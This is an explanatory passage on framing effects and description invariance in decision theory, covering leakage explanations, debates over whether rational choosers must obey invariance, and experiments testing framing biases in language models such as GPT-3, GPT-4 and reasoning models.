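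Suppose a listener knows only that the die has five sides of one colour, and thinks black is equally likely to be the rare or the common one. If the speaker says black came up three times out of six, the listener should be 70% confident that black is rare, since 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 0.70. If the speaker says white came up three times out of six, the listener should be only 21% confident that black is rare. The two reports are logically equivalent, yet a sensible listener would bet differently depending on which one they heard.

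Listeners do seem to pick up such hints. Sher and McKenzie gave participants a full cup and an empty cup, and asked them to pour water from one into the other and then put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on the table. Both cups were half full after pouring, but participants asked for a half-empty cup more often chose the one that had started full. The same happened with requests for a cup one quarter or three quarters full. Participants could not guess the purpose of the experiment afterwards, so they were probably not consciously analysing the wording.

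A description can also reveal the speaker's opinion. In an experiment by Duchon and colleagues (1989), people gave a research team more money if they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than if they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie tested how speakers choose between such descriptions. They told some people about a brilliant team working on difficult projects and others about an incompetent team with the same success rate. When participants completed a sentence about the team for a supervisor, those told about the brilliant team were much more likely to mention its successes. A supervisor who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think well of the team, even after working out the number of failures.

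The same reasoning applies to ground beef. A shopper who does not know how much fat beef usually contains can infer from "85% lean" that this beef is leaner than average. In a more recent experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, people rated the beef as leaner, compared with other beef on the market, when the label said "85% lean" than when it said "15% fat". Someone who prefers the first label for this reason is not violating description invariance, because the labels are not information equivalent.

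This defence applies only if the listener is unsure about something the speaker knows, such as the usual amount of fat. In an experiment, the researcher assigns the wording at random, so it carries no information, although participants usually don't know this. Sher and McKenzie claim only that leakage justifies the direction of attribute framing effects. To justify their size, someone would have to measure how much a speaker's choice of words reveals and compare this with how far listeners change their ratings.

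### Leakage in the disease problem

Sher and McKenzie are much less certain about risky choices. They write that "we do not know" whether important information leaks from the wording of these problems. They ran an unpublished experiment in which participants read complete descriptions of the two programmes, said which they preferred, and then described both to a committee that would choose between them. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, as did 48% of those who preferred the gamble.

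If a committee member thought the speaker was equally likely to prefer either programme, hearing the sure option described by lives saved would raise the probability that the speaker preferred that option from 50% to 63%, and hearing it described by deaths would lower the probability to 27%. But most people described the gamble in the same mixed way whichever programme they preferred, as a one-third probability that 600 people would be saved and a two-thirds probability that 600 would die. The disease problem instead uses "saved" for both options or "die" for both.

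Sher and McKenzie told participants which programme to argue for and required them to use a single wording for both options. Participants promoting the sure option were more likely to choose "saved". Sher and McKenzie acknowledge that the task is artificial, because participants may have been imagining how listeners would react instead of speaking as they normally would.

Seventeen years after that work, McKenzie and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet established the kind of fact that a leakage explanation of risky-choice framing needs. The fact would have to lead speakers to describe both options as gains and also give listeners a reason to prefer the sure one. A speaker's preference might be such a fact, but only if the speaker knows something that the listener does not. It is hard to see what that would be in the disease problem, which states every outcome and probability.

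Leakage could therefore explain all, some or none of the 10 points that remained in DeKay's experiment. The "at least" reading is unlikely to explain them, because complete descriptions already include everyone's outcome.

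## Whether a rational person must obey invariance

Suppose two descriptions of the same options are complete and the speaker's choice of wording reveals nothing further. Someone who still takes the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other cannot claim to have answered different questions. Tversky and Kahneman regard such a person as irrational. Their critics reply that a rational person may sometimes choose differently under the two wordings, either because neither option is better or because each description draws attention to a genuine reason.

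### The case for invariance

The wording of the disease problem does not change what either programme would do for the 600 people. Someone who cares about those people therefore has no reason to choose differently when only the wording changes. If they do, whoever writes the question can steer their choice. Tversky and Kahneman add that people who violate invariance are also likely to violate dominance, as their students did when they chose the worse pair of gambles.

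No particular attitude to risk is irrational under this argument. Kahneman and Tversky presume that people are entitled to their own values, including caution about gains and boldness about losses. But the same outcome can be described as a gain or a loss, so these attitudes can lead to opposite choices in the same problem.

In 1986, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that no theory can both describe how people choose and prescribe how they should. They argued that framing effects are too common for an accurate description to leave out, and that invariance is "normatively indispensable". The replications make it hard to dispute that framing effects are common, so critics deny that invariance is indispensable.

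Invariance requires consistent answers but doesn't determine which description people should treat as standard. Kahneman and Tversky ask whether officials should judge a health policy by total deaths in the population, by deaths from all diseases or by deaths from the disease in question. Saving 200 people seems like a large effect compared with 600 expected deaths but a tiny one compared with a country's annual total. They advise describing a problem in several ways and checking whether the preference stays the same.

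Tversky and Kahneman's definition of invariance already let the decision maker judge whether two descriptions are equivalent. In 2000, Kahneman defended this lenient test because it avoids relying on experts to decide what the words mean. Under this test, people who choose differently between two versions are incoherent only if they themselves see no difference that justifies it.

Under the lenient test, people's opinions are part of the evidence. Kahneman wrote in 2002 that people who show framing effects "wish their minds were able to avoid them". But McKenzie and colleagues point out that he and Tversky supported this claim only with anecdotes.

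### Whether people want to obey it

In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects* (Frisch, 1989), 31 students answered nine pairs of problems, then saw each pair together and said whether the two situations should be treated the same way. In the disease problem, 65% had responded differently to the two versions, but only 10% thought they should be treated differently. At least 17 of the 20 students who responded differently were therefore inconsistent by their own standard. But students had rated their preferences from 1 to 10, so some may have shifted only slightly.

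Other pairs produced the opposite result. One was about how often people would play tennis over the next six months with a painful elbow, either after paying $300 to join a club or without having paid. About three quarters of the students answered the two versions differently, and about as many thought the payment should matter. Economists say it shouldn't, because the money is gone whether or not they play. But having paid and not having paid are different situations, so these students were rejecting the rule that past costs should be ignored, not description invariance.

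Frisch got less clear results from the disease problem in 1993. According to McKenzie and colleagues, 69% of the people who answered inconsistently in one experiment said both versions should be treated the same, but only 47% did in another. So Kahneman's claim describes many of these people, but far from all.

People who reject invariance may not have understood it. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky discussed the idea that the better people understand a truly rational principle, the more readily they should accept it. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by giving people short arguments for and against invariance.

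Two of their three experiments used attribute framing. In one, just over half of the participants thought a patient would do well to be influenced by whether a doctor said "80% cured" or "20% remain sick", and the arguments made no significant difference. In the other, 45% rated ground beef differently under its lean and fat labels. After seeing the two labels together, 15% changed a rating, and after reading both arguments, only 2% did. Since a speaker's choice of words can convey information in both cases, these answers are weak evidence of whether people accept invariance when the wording conveys no information.

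The third experiment used a version of the disease problem. Under gain wording, 71% of participants chose the sure option, compared with 55% under loss wording. About 20% of participants individually showed a framing effect. McKenzie and colleagues then showed participants the two versions side by side, told them that only the wording differed, and asked them to rate how reasonable it was to answer the two differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.4. It was 1.3 among participants who had shown a framing effect and 0.1 among the rest.

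Participants then read two arguments, which hardly changed their ratings. One was that only outcomes and probabilities matter. The other was that a person can reasonably aim either to guarantee some survivors or to create a chance that everyone survives, and that different descriptions may bring out different aims.

This result counts against the claim that people generally regret their framing effects, but it does not show that they reject invariance. People who have just given two different answers have a motive to call the difference reasonable. The researchers also analysed only the 53% who passed a comprehension question about the arguments. Calling different answers "reasonable" is also a weaker judgement than saying the two versions should be treated differently, which may be why Frisch's students in 1989 seemed much more attached to consistency.

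Thinking harder about a single version doesn't seem to reduce framing effects. When LeBoeuf and Shafir asked half their participants to justify their choices, those participants showed framing effects as often as the others. A person can give a good justification for saving 200 people without considering the 400 who die.

### Showing people their own inconsistencies

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) used monetary stakes, rather than opinions alone, to test whether people accept rules for choosing between lotteries. It showed 110 participants, mostly students, several such rules, with the lotteries represented by coloured circles. Participants could have a rule applied to their choices or choose for themselves. For example, someone who adopted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C would automatically receive A instead of C.

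Participants then chose between actual lotteries, in questions likely to make them break the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule or leave the conflict alone.

| Rule | Adopted the rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way when the same pair returns | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
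| Irrelevant alternatives: keep the same favourite when a rejected option disappears | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: ignore which lottery two mixtures share | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence: keep the same preference after mixing both options with a third | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

The first column of figures gives percentages of participants, and the others give percentages of conflicts. In the remaining conflicts, participants usually changed their choices but still broke the rule. Overall, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of conflicts and dropped the rule in only 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the chooser's own standards.

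Participants might have just liked following rules, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. Only about 10% adopted these. But those who did sometimes changed their choices to fit, which suggests that some revisions come from a wish to make choices match the rules one has adopted.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. When revising their choices, participants favoured the standard rule over its opposite only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The comparison for consistency is uninformative because the original data contain only seven conflicts with the opposite rule. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, with smaller effects.

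Participants adopted stochastic dominance more often than any other rule but left many conflicts with it unresolved, perhaps because they did not see the problem even after an explanation. That fits Tversky and Kahneman's view that people accept dominance in the abstract and miss it in complicated lotteries. Independence, a form of the cancellation principle, is more controversial. Bayle and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Humphrey and Kruse in which people continued to violate it after reading Savage's arguments in its favour. In an online experiment with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that those with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking usually resolved conflicts with independence by obeying it, while those with above-average scores were about as likely to drop it as to obey it. If reflection reliably led people to accept independence, the higher scorers should have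 been at least as willing to obey it as the lower scorers.

None of the six rules is description invariance. The closest, consistency, concerns the same pair of lotteries in the same words. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, came closer to testing invariance by describing the same hypothetical retirement investments in different ways. In one pair of questions, students chose between a safer and a riskier investment, first as gambles with several stages and then with the overall probabilities worked out. Those who chose differently saw both answers together and said whether it made sense to choose the same way in both. They could then change either answer, both or neither.

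Among the 237 students who took part in two sessions a few weeks apart, inconsistent answers fell from 22.4% of possible cases to 8.4%. The students might have guessed that the researchers wanted changes, so the researchers also asked them to reconsider answers that were already consistent. Students revised those only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% for inconsistent answers. This rules out a general habit of changing answers when asked, but students could still have thought the researchers wanted consistency.

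On one principle, however, students were no more consistent at the end than at the start. The questions testing it differed in what might have happened but did not. Benjamin and colleagues link this result to reference points, which prospect theory also uses to explain the disease and money problems. People may be willing to correct a failure to multiply probabilities but still think a reference point should matter.

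*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that only a handful of experiments have tried to distinguish mistakes from intentional violations. The results so far suggest that many people want to be consistent about lotteries once they see that their choices conflict, but that people disagree about the disease problem. So by Kahneman's lenient test, the same pair of answers can be incoherent for one person and not for another.

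### When neither option is better

McKenzie and colleagues argue that framing effects need not be irrational even when the wording reveals nothing. Their target is an assumption behind the usual argument for invariance, which runs as follows:

1. For any two options, a rational person prefers one of them or values them exactly equally.
2. Exact equality is rare, because the slightest improvement to one option would break the tie.
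3. One of the options is therefore almost always better by that person's values.
4. If the wording conveys nothing relevant, the same option is better under both descriptions.
5. Someone who chooses differently has therefore chosen the worse option at least once.

McKenzie and colleagues, like some economists, reject the first step, the axiom of completeness, as a requirement of rationality. A person may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact price at which they would switch from wanting the hat to wanting the money. They have no preference between the hat and $15, but they don't value the two equally either, because then they would have to prefer $16 to the hat. Their preferences are incomplete because they haven't ranked some pairs of options.

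The same thing can happen when options have several qualities. Suppose that a tenant scores flats for quiet and light, and gives quiet somewhere between two and three times as much weight. The scores for A, B and D below come from an abstract example by McKenzie and colleagues, and C is a slightly darker version of B:

| Flat | Quiet | Light | Total if quiet counts double | Total if quiet counts triple |
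|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 19.5 |
| C | 4 | 7.4 | 15.4 | 19.4 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 14 | 18 |

A is better than D at any weight in the tenant's range. But A is better than B only if quiet counts more than 2.5 times as much as light, and the tenant's values don't determine whether it does. Suppose one letting agent lists the flats in order of quiet, and another lists the same flats and scores in order of light. The tenant might pick A from the first list and B from the second. Neither pick is a mistake, because neither flat is worse than the other by the tenant's values.

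The tenant's choice has changed, but the tenant's preferences have not, since A and B are unranked under both lists. The argument is therefore compatible with invariance of preferences, but if it is right, a rational person's choices need not always be invariant.

Incomplete preferences do not excuse choosing D over A, or C over B. They also don't excuse every combination of choices. Suppose the tenant starts with B, swaps it for A after reading the list ordered by quiet, and then swaps A for C after reading the list ordered by light. Each swap is between unranked flats, but the tenant ends up with C, a darker version of B.

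McKenzie and colleagues accept that choices that are harmless separately can be harmful together, and give the dominated pair of gambles as an example. They suggest that people protect themselves by sticking to their earlier arbitrary choices. A tenant who remembers giving up B would refuse C. This works if people notice how their decisions are connected, but most of Tversky and Kahneman's students did not, even when both decisions were on the same page.

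McKenzie and colleagues also doubt that such carefully built traps are common outside the laboratory. Experience may not teach people to avoid them, because Tversky and Kahneman argue that people learn from their choices only when they get quick and accurate feedback. People often make an important decision only once, see its results late, and never find out what the other option would have brought.

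Both programmes in the disease problem save the same number of people on average, so someone who values every life equally and doesn't mind risk is indifferent between them. Even if their preferences are complete, they can choose differently under the two wordings without making a mistake. So can someone who does mind risk but doesn't know exactly how many expected lives they would give up for certainty. The same defence applies in the $300 and $500 problems to someone with no settled view on whether $400 for certain is better than an even chance of $300 or $500.

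But this only covers people who lack a preference. Some of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents still wanted to give conflicting answers after rereading both versions. If they judged the sure programme to be better in one version and worse in the other, their two judgements cannot both be right, because both versions describe the same programmes. An experiment that records only choices cannot distinguish people who made such judgements from people who had no preference and simply picked one. Researchers would need to let people answer that neither programme is better, and then measure how much of the framing effect remains among those who express a preference.

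McKenzie and colleagues have shown that a framing effect alone does not prove irrationality, but not that the people in these experiments had incomplete preferences. Their argument also makes irrationality harder to detect, because researchers must know something about what a person values before they can infer a mistake from inconsistency.

### Agamemnon's two descriptions

Preferences can be incomplete because of imprecision or because a person's values conflict. McKenzie and colleagues cite Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who felt obliged both to leave home to fight the Nazis and to stay with his mother. In *Against extensionality*, Bermúdez (2022) goes further and argues that a rational person facing such a conflict can have different preferences under descriptions they know to be equivalent.

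His main example is from Aeschylus. Agamemnon is leading the Greek fleet to Troy, but the goddess Artemis has stopped the wind, and he can only sail if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Bermúdez describes his preferences like this:

- he prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people
- he prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter

Agamemnon knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls Agamemnon's preferences quasi-cyclical. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea has truly cyclical preferences. Bermúdez holds that Agamemnon does not, because people always choose between outcomes seen in a certain way, never between bare outcomes.

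Bermúdez argues that preferences can rationally depend on how an option is described, because of how people form them. Standard decision theory takes preferences as given and requires only that they be consistent. But people form preferences for reasons, and a description can make some reasons vivid and others easy to miss. Agamemnon would overlook the horror of killing his daughter if he thought only of obedience, and his duty to the fleet if he thought only of her. A careful person should consider both descriptions, and Bermúdez argues that the resulting preferences are rational because the process that produced them is rational.

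He defends only those framing effects in which people know the descriptions are equivalent and face a problem too complex for any single description to capture. In the standard experiments, he says, people usually fail to notice the equivalence and tend to backtrack when someone points it out.

Bermúdez's everyday example is self-control. Someone who plans to wake up with a clear head may prefer another drink when the moment comes. But they may also prefer "having resisted temptation" to the drink, although resisting and waking up with a clear head are the same outcome. If they think of the outcome as having resisted temptation, they can do what they planned without acting against their preferences. Bermúdez cites a 1975 experiment by Walter Mischel and Nancy Baker, in which children could have one treat at once or wait for a larger reward. Those told to think of marshmallows as white, puffy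 clouds waited 13 minutes on average, while those told to think of them as yummy and chewy waited 5 minutes.

This shows that redescribing a temptation can be useful, but not that the two descriptions are equivalent. Bermúdez says that the value of having resisted may include pride, or evidence that one will resist again. If so, "a clear head in the morning" leaves out part of the outcome, much as "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400. A full description would include both the clear head and the pride, and the person could then have a single preference about it. (Whether pride should count as part of the outcome depends on how finely a decision theory distinguishes outcomes.)

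A similar objection applies to Agamemnon. He has strong reasons both for and against the sacrifice, but that is different from ranking it both above and below the alternative. His two preferences may hold only when other things are equal. Obeying a goddess is better than failing the fleet if obeying her does no other harm, but he actually has to choose between failing the fleet and killing his daughter in obedience to Artemis. Bermúdez would reply that combining the descriptions in this way cannot resolve every conflict. That may be true, but then it seems more natural to say that Agamemnon has no preference between the two acts than that he has two opposite ones.

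Quasi-cyclical preferences can cost a person money, just as truly cyclical ones can. If Agamemnon had decided on the sacrifice, an adviser could call it murder and charge him a little to cancel it, then call it obedience and charge him again to reinstate it, leaving him with his original plan and less money. Since Agamemnon knows that both descriptions apply, he might recognize the trick and refuse to pay. But to refuse for a reason other than suspicion, he would need to decide what he thinks of the act under both descriptions at once, and his quasi-cyclical preferences don't determine that.

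Critics replied to Bermúdez in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which had published his article. One argued that he had misdescribed Agamemnon's preferences, and that the right description depends on what a preference is. If a preference is a judgement about which act is better overall, it is hard to see how one act could be both better and worse than another. If it is a disposition to act, Agamemnon could well be disposed to act differently depending on what he is thinking about, but this would not make either action rational.

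Another critic questioned whether the process that produces these preferences is rational. People may evaluate gains and losses sensibly once they have a reference point, but if they set the reference point in a biased way, their choice will be biased too. Bermúdez's argument therefore works better for someone who deliberately looks for every relevant description than for someone who accepts the first one they read. Kahneman and Tversky similarly advised describing a problem in several ways before trusting a preference.

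Other critics agreed that people can have conflicting values, but described the result as incomplete preferences. They also asked for an account of how a rational person should combine these values. The leading formal theories of choice do not provide one, because they assume that preferences are already complete.

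## Language models choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble

Early tests of framing in language models used OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) gave it 704 versions of the disease problem. The number of people at risk ranged from 60 to 6,000, and the sure option saved between one sixth and five sixths of them. The gamble's chance of saving everyone always equaled the fraction saved by the sure option, so both options saved the same number on average. Jones and Steinhardt also swapped the order of the options and the labels A and B.

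| Share saved by the sure option | Gambled, "saved" | Gambled, "die" | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than half | 11.3% | 60.0% | 48.7 |
| Half | 21.9% | 46.9% | 25.0 |
| More than half | 84.4% | 93.8% | 9.4 |

The first row includes the original share of one third, and its gap is close to the 50 points that Tversky and Kahneman found. The prompts used the phrase "exactly 200 people", so GPT-3 probably didn't interpret 200 as a minimum. But when the chance of saving everyone was high, it usually gambled under both wordings. Prospect theory predicts that people would still choose the sure option under gain wording, so GPT-3's choices did not fully match the theory.

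Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 a pair of money problems modeled on Tversky and Kahneman's $300 and $500 problems. In the problem that started with $1,000, GPT-3 had a 52% probability of choosing an even chance of winning another $1,000 over a sure gain of $500. In the problem that started with $2,000, it had a 62% probability of choosing an even chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $500. Both problems offer a final $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so the framing gap is 10 percentage points.

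A larger inconsistency in the same data ran opposite to the human one. GPT-3 had a 22% probability of choosing a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. Its probability of choosing the $4,000 gamble rose to 67% when a first stage with a 75% chance of ending the game was followed by a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000. The overall chances are the same in both versions, but people choose the $4,000 gamble less often in the two-stage one. Binz and Schulz were looking for human biases and counted a difference only if it ran in the human direction, but a test of description invariance should count differences in either direction.

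Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave the original disease problem to chatbots. In March 2023, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard both chose the sure programme when the outcomes were worded as gains and the gamble when they were worded as losses. In August, ChatGPT-3.5 and the newly added GPT-4 did the same, but an updated Bard chose the sure programme under both wordings.

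The update may not explain Bard's change, because Talboy and Fuller print only one answer per wording from each session. Bard had already wavered in March, when it answered the loss wording by naming the gamble and then added that it might choose the sure programme. GPT-4's answers are more informative. It correctly calculated that the two programmes had the same average outcome, but it broke the tie differently under each wording. Under the gain wording, it found that both save 200 people on average and chose the sure one for its guarantee. Under the loss wording, it found that both lead to 400 deaths on average and chose the gamble for its chance that nobody dies.

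### Problems the models may have read before

The disease problem appears in textbooks, articles and websites, so it is probably in models' training text. That text may also describe how people answer and explain why the two answers should match. A model could therefore reverse its choice because it is repeating the human result, or keep the same choice because it is repeating the explanation. Talboy and Fuller's loss-worded prompt also mentions "a second group of subjects", which makes the experiment easy to recognise.

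Binz and Schulz found signs of this with another famous puzzle. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to say which to turn over to test whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Most people get this puzzle wrong, but GPT-3 correctly answered A and 7. When Binz and Schulz listed the cards in the order 4, 7, A and K, it answered A and K.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, on well-known problems and edited versions of them. One problem asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. The second option can never be more likely than the first. Jev was right all 500 times on the original problem and wrong all 500 times on the edited one.

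On the original framing problem, Jev chose the sure option every time under gain wording and 97% of the time under loss wording. Jev always selects the option to which it gives the higher probability, so its choices, like those of a model at temperature 0, hide shifts that leave the same option more probable. The average probability it gave the gamble was 34 points higher under loss wording. In the edited version, it was 11 points lower under loss wording, although Jev chose the sure option every time. The shift on the original problem was therefore a poor predictor of the shift on the edited one, but a single edited problem cannot show that Jev had learned the human pattern from the famous text.

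### Six models and seven information cards

To rely less on the disease problem, Chandramouli and Gernand added three other topics. Their four scenarios were an outbreak threatening 600 people, a reserve fund of $600,000, a storm threatening 600 units of city equipment, and a wildfire threatening 600 hectares of forest. In every scenario, the safe option saves a third for certain, and the gamble saves everything or nothing. The gamble's chance of success is one in three for the outbreak and the storm, and between 10% and 50% for the fund and the wildfire.

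Each scenario also had a mirrored version in the opposite frame, so "200 people are saved for certain" became "400 people will die for certain". Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven cards with more information about the options, or none. With two paraphrases of each original scenario, this came to 11,520 runs across the six models. Chandramouli and Gernand excluded one run.

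Their main comparison leaves out the paraphrases, so each topic counts equally in both frames:

| Model | Safe option with no cards, gain / loss | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
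| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The gaps are differences between unrounded percentages. With no cards, five of the six gaps are larger than the 22 to 30 points usual in people. But each percentage comes from one model answering four prompts 30 times each, not from 120 people. One person who answered the same question 30 times might also choose the same way nearly every time, and could show a gap of 0 or 100 points. Averaging over many people produces a gap between those extremes.

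The effect did not depend on the disease story. When Chandramouli and Gernand used only the original scenarios, in which the loss-worded topics were the storm and the wildfire, every model still had a gap of at least 23 points with no cards.

The framing gap also depended on the exact wording. Across the original wording and the two paraphrases, the gap with no cards varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. The paraphrases kept the same numbers and frame, and only made changes like replacing "200 people are saved for certain" with "200 people will definitely be saved". An experiment with a single wording could therefore give a very misleading estimate of a model's framing gap.

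### Why the cards narrowed the gap

Chandramouli and Gernand decided before most of the runs that a gap within 10 points in either direction would matter little in practice. Only two of the 18 results with cards, GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two, had a confidence interval entirely inside that range. Still, 17 of the 18 gaps were smaller than the same model's gap with no cards. The experiment does not establish, however, that models rely less on the wording when they know more.

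Most of the cards give reasons against the gamble. In the outbreak scenario, the gamble takes two weeks to work and has unknown side effects. In the fund and wildfire scenarios, the worst-case card describes a total loss as "likely". These cards gave models that gambled under loss wording new reasons to choose the sure option. Under gain wording, most models already chose it nearly every time and could hardly choose it more often. The gap between the two wordings would therefore shrink even if the models were just as sensitive to wording as before.

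The cards also supply information missing from the options. Each scenario gives either how much the safe option keeps or how much it loses, and people show a smaller framing gap when they are given both. Under loss wording, the missing amount is on the benefits card. When GPT-4.1 could open at most two cards, it opened that one in only 12% of all runs, and so in at most about a quarter of the loss-worded runs. Its share of safe choices under loss wording rose from 38% to 89%, so the completed description can explain only part of the rise. GPT-4.1 mostly opened the worst-case and reliability cards, which emphasize the gamble's risks.

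The prompt format also changed, because a model answered immediately when there were no cards but otherwise chose its cards first and answered in a second turn. This alone might affect its answer. The format was the same for two and four cards, and between those two conditions the gap fell by 7 to 13 points in four models but rose by 8 in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

Models don't always reject a gamble after seeing reasons against it. In the loss-framed version of the fund scenario, GPT-4o-mini chose the safe option in only 19 of 90 runs with cards, even though it nearly always opened the worst-case card.

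For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak scenario worded in terms of deaths. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of runs of that scenario and GPT-4o in 66%, while both chose it in at least 96% of runs of every other scenario. This scenario is the closest to the textbook problem, so the models may have been repeating a familiar answer. It is also the only one that mentions people dying, which could also explain the difference. Chandramouli and Gernand did not separate the two explanations.

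They also gave the cards to 198 students, who could open them one at a time and stop whenever they liked:

| Cards opened | Safe option, gain wording | Safe option, loss wording | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 69% of 112 decisions | 49% of 213 | 19 (8 to 30) |
| 2 or 3 | 66% of 71 | 70% of 50 | −4 (−18 to 12) |
| 4 | 67% of 213 | 61% of 133 | 6 (−6 to 17) |

Across all decisions, the figures were 67% under gain wording and 56% under loss wording. But the loss-worded scenarios covered different topics and always came last, when the students were opening fewer cards, perhaps because they were tired. Students who read little may also differ in other ways from those who read everything. The table therefore can't show that reading the cards made anyone less sensitive to wording.

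### Reasoning and conversational models

Chandramouli and Gernand tested only models that answered without working through the problem first. Ge and colleagues tested 20 models, including some that worked through the problem before answering. Seven were commercial or hosted models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, DeepSeek Chat and R1, and Claude Haiku 4.5. The rest were smaller open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, including six versions of Olmo 3 saved partway through training. They also gave the same choices to 360 people in the United States.

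They used three pairs of options, first with the amounts as winnings and then with the same amounts as losses:

| Option A | Option B | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for sure | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

They then compared each model with an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher average payoff. Across all the questions, the choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with this chooser's, while those of the other four hosted models had correlations below 0.5. The correlation for people was 0.14, though Ge and colleagues had picked pairs on which people tend not to choose the higher average payoff. Neither group of models closely resembled people. The highest correlation between a hosted model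 and people was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the order of two options leaves the problem unchanged, so this part of the experiment does test description invariance. The reasoning models made almost the same choices in either order, while the conversational models often did not. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports a similar failure, in which models gave different weights to identical investment portfolios when their labels or positions were swapped.

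Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. All the hosted models then moved away from maximising, the conversational ones much more than the reasoning ones. However, a history contains less information than a stated probability. Even 100 payoffs give an estimate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is far too large to distinguish a 33% chance from a 34% chance. A model can therefore answer the two formats differently without being inconsistent.

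To find what separates the two groups, Ge and colleagues compared open models from the same family. They fitted a version of prospect theory to each model's choices, with a parameter for how reliably the model takes the option that the formula values more. A value near 0 means choosing at random, and 1,000 is the maximum the fit allowed. These are the values for gains and losses:

| Family | Conversational version | Reasoning version |
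|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 57 and 0.01 | 1,000 and 403 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 56 and 0.01 | 726 and 1,000 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 215 and 121 | 1,000 and 1,000 |

Training for mathematical reasoning is a plausible explanation, because the paired models are the same size and closely related. But such training also teaches a model to work through a problem before it answers, so either the skill or the habit could matter. The Olmo pair suggests that the habit is important. According to Ge and colleagues' appendix, the conversational version of Olmo began from an early checkpoint of the reasoning version, so it had already had some training in reasoning, yet it still ended up among the conversational models. Running one model with its thinking step on and then off would separate the two explanations better.

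Asking for an explanation does not replace that test. Most models came closer to maximising when Ge and colleagues asked for a one-sentence explanation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of the improvement. The prompts asked for the choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could choose first and justify it afterwards.

### Why frame consistency is not description invariance

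Ge and colleagues report that conversational models are sensitive to gain and loss framing and that reasoning models are not. Their evidence is a score for frame consistency. If p(gain) is the probability of taking an option when the amounts are winnings, and p(loss) is the probability of taking it when they are losses, then

frame consistency = 1 − the average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

A model gets a perfect score only if it reverses every choice when winnings become losses. Winning and losing the same amount are different outcomes, so the score does not measure description invariance.

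A model that always chooses the option with the higher average payoff gets a perfect score. When gains are turned into losses, the option with the higher average gain becomes the one with the higher average loss, so the model switches to the other option. The reasoning models' high scores therefore add little to the finding that they nearly maximise average payoff.

Someone with a strong framing effect can also get a perfect frame consistency score of 1. In Tversky and Kahneman's value function, the value of a loss is −2.25 times that of an equal gain. Turning all the winnings into losses therefore multiplies the value of each option by −2.25, which reverses their ranking as long as the decision weights stay the same. Someone who chose by this function would score 1, yet would take the sure programme when 200 people "will be saved" and gamble when 400 "will die".

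In Binz and Schulz's data, GPT-3 had a 28% probability of choosing an 80% chance of winning $4,000 over a sure $3,000, and a 69% probability of choosing the gamble when the same amounts were losses. Its frame consistency on this pair would be 0.97, even though its preference reversed between gains and losses. Ge and colleagues were surprised that people seemed much less affected by framing than conversational models, but this score is high when people make the reversal that prospect theory predicts.

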